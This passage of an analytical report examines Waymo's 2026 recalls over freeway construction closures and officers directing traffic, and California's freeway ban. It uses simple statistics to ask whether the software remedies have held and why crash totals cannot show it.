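e^(−14/9) ≈ 21%

An operator could easily have taken a quiet summer as proof that the fix worked.

### California's ban and the second recall

On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV noted that these incidents came after an earlier restriction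 and after Waymo's corrective action.

The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work and that its driverless cars recognise and respond correctly to situations such as roadworks or an approaching fire engine. The DMV will then review the corrections and decide whether freeway driving can resume. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. It has also paused driverless freeway service in its other markets, but continues to drive on ordinary streets.

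The DMV's published conditions do not include a number, so it is unclear how much evidence would be enough. To show that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures they meet, Waymo would need about 3,000 different closures without a failure. On test drives, the specialist should intervene before the car reaches the workers, so engineers then have to work out whether it would have stayed out of the closed lane by itself.

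Waymo filed its second freeway recall on 19 November and said it was still working on the remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). At the end of November, the only measure in force was keeping the cars off freeways.

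### Why did the freeway problem return?

The fixes' incomplete coverage is the best explanation for the change from April to May. The measures taken after Phoenix dealt mainly with information about closures, while the Bay Area events involved how the cars perceived a closure and weighed it against other hazards.

The autumn events are harder to explain. Waymo attributes them to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, which could mean that the June update covered common layouts but not rarer ones. The traffic break on Interstate 280 was different. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it would not have helped a car that met patrol cars on an otherwise normal freeway.

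A later software release could also have caused a regression, as one did with the school buses. A regression could explain why a quiet summer was followed by eleven events in six weeks, but so could a change in where the cars drove or where crews were working. Unlike the June recall, the November recall includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, so the earlier remedy may never have applied to some of the cars.

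More exposure to closures probably also contributed. Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September, and the second recall covers 16% more vehicles than the first. That growth alone could not explain so many events, but freeway miles may have grown faster than the fleet. Waymo would have to publish how many closures its cars met before and after the update to show how much exposure mattered.

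### The recall over manual traffic control

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, covering junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that prompted it. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

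The car had stopped when the officer instructed it to but then driven on too soon, much as other Waymo cars had done with school buses. A test that ends once the car has stopped would miss both problems. A better test would hide the officer from the car for several seconds and check that it still waits.

Waymo began installing the remedy in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. A few weeks without another such crash would be very weak evidence that the remedy works, because only one had been reported before it. The company could learn more by counting how often a car starts moving before an officer has released it, whether or not it hits anything.

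### Waymo's overall crash record

Waymo says its cars crash much less often than human drivers. In June 2026 it claimed 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, over more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* gives the same result as a 92% reduction. By November the company was claiming a 95% reduction in serious crashes, as Rivers reports. The Los Angeles Times analysis found a falling crash rate but did not test these comparisons with human drivers.

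Even if the figures are right, they can't be used to tell whether a particular fix has held. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 100 school buses a year, and one pass in 1,000 injures a child, or about one child every ten years. An update that prevented every illegal pass would make children safer but have no visible effect on the fleet's annual crash statistics. Whether a good average can excuse such violations is a separate dispute.

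The absence of collisions is not very reassuring either when there are only a few events. None of the eleven closed-lane events listed in the second freeway recall led to a collision. If they were independent, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a collision in such an event would be

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 24%

The three cars on 9 November probably entered the same closure, so the events were not all independent and the true limit is higher. Operators have to track the dangerous behaviour itself, because waiting for enough collisions to measure a fix's effect would mean accepting the injuries.

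### Remedies that may have held

The most promising example is Waymo's May 2025 recall for collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NBC Washington reports at least seven low-speed crashes with no injuries between 2022 and 2024. Waymo released an update in November 2024 and had installed it in all 1,212 affected vehicles by late December.

None of Waymo's later recalls was for this problem; they concerned school buses, floods, freeway closures and officers directing traffic. At a rate of seven crashes in three years, Waymo would have expected four or five more in the 23 months to the end of November 2026, even without any growth in its fleet. The chance of having none at that rate would be about 1%. But the lack of a second recall does not prove that there were no crashes, since a company may not file a new one for a single light bump against a chain. A count of collisions with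 barriers before and after the update would be better evidence.

Zoox's recalls for hard braking, for moving off beside a fallen person and for undetected smoke concern different behaviours, so the later ones don't show that an earlier remedy failed. But the lack of a repeat recall is only weak evidence that the remedies worked, because Zoox had just 105 vehicles at the time of the smoke recall. A remaining fault that appeared once a month in a fleet of 3,871 vehicles, the number in Waymo's first freeway recall, would appear about once every three years in 105 vehicles driven the same way.
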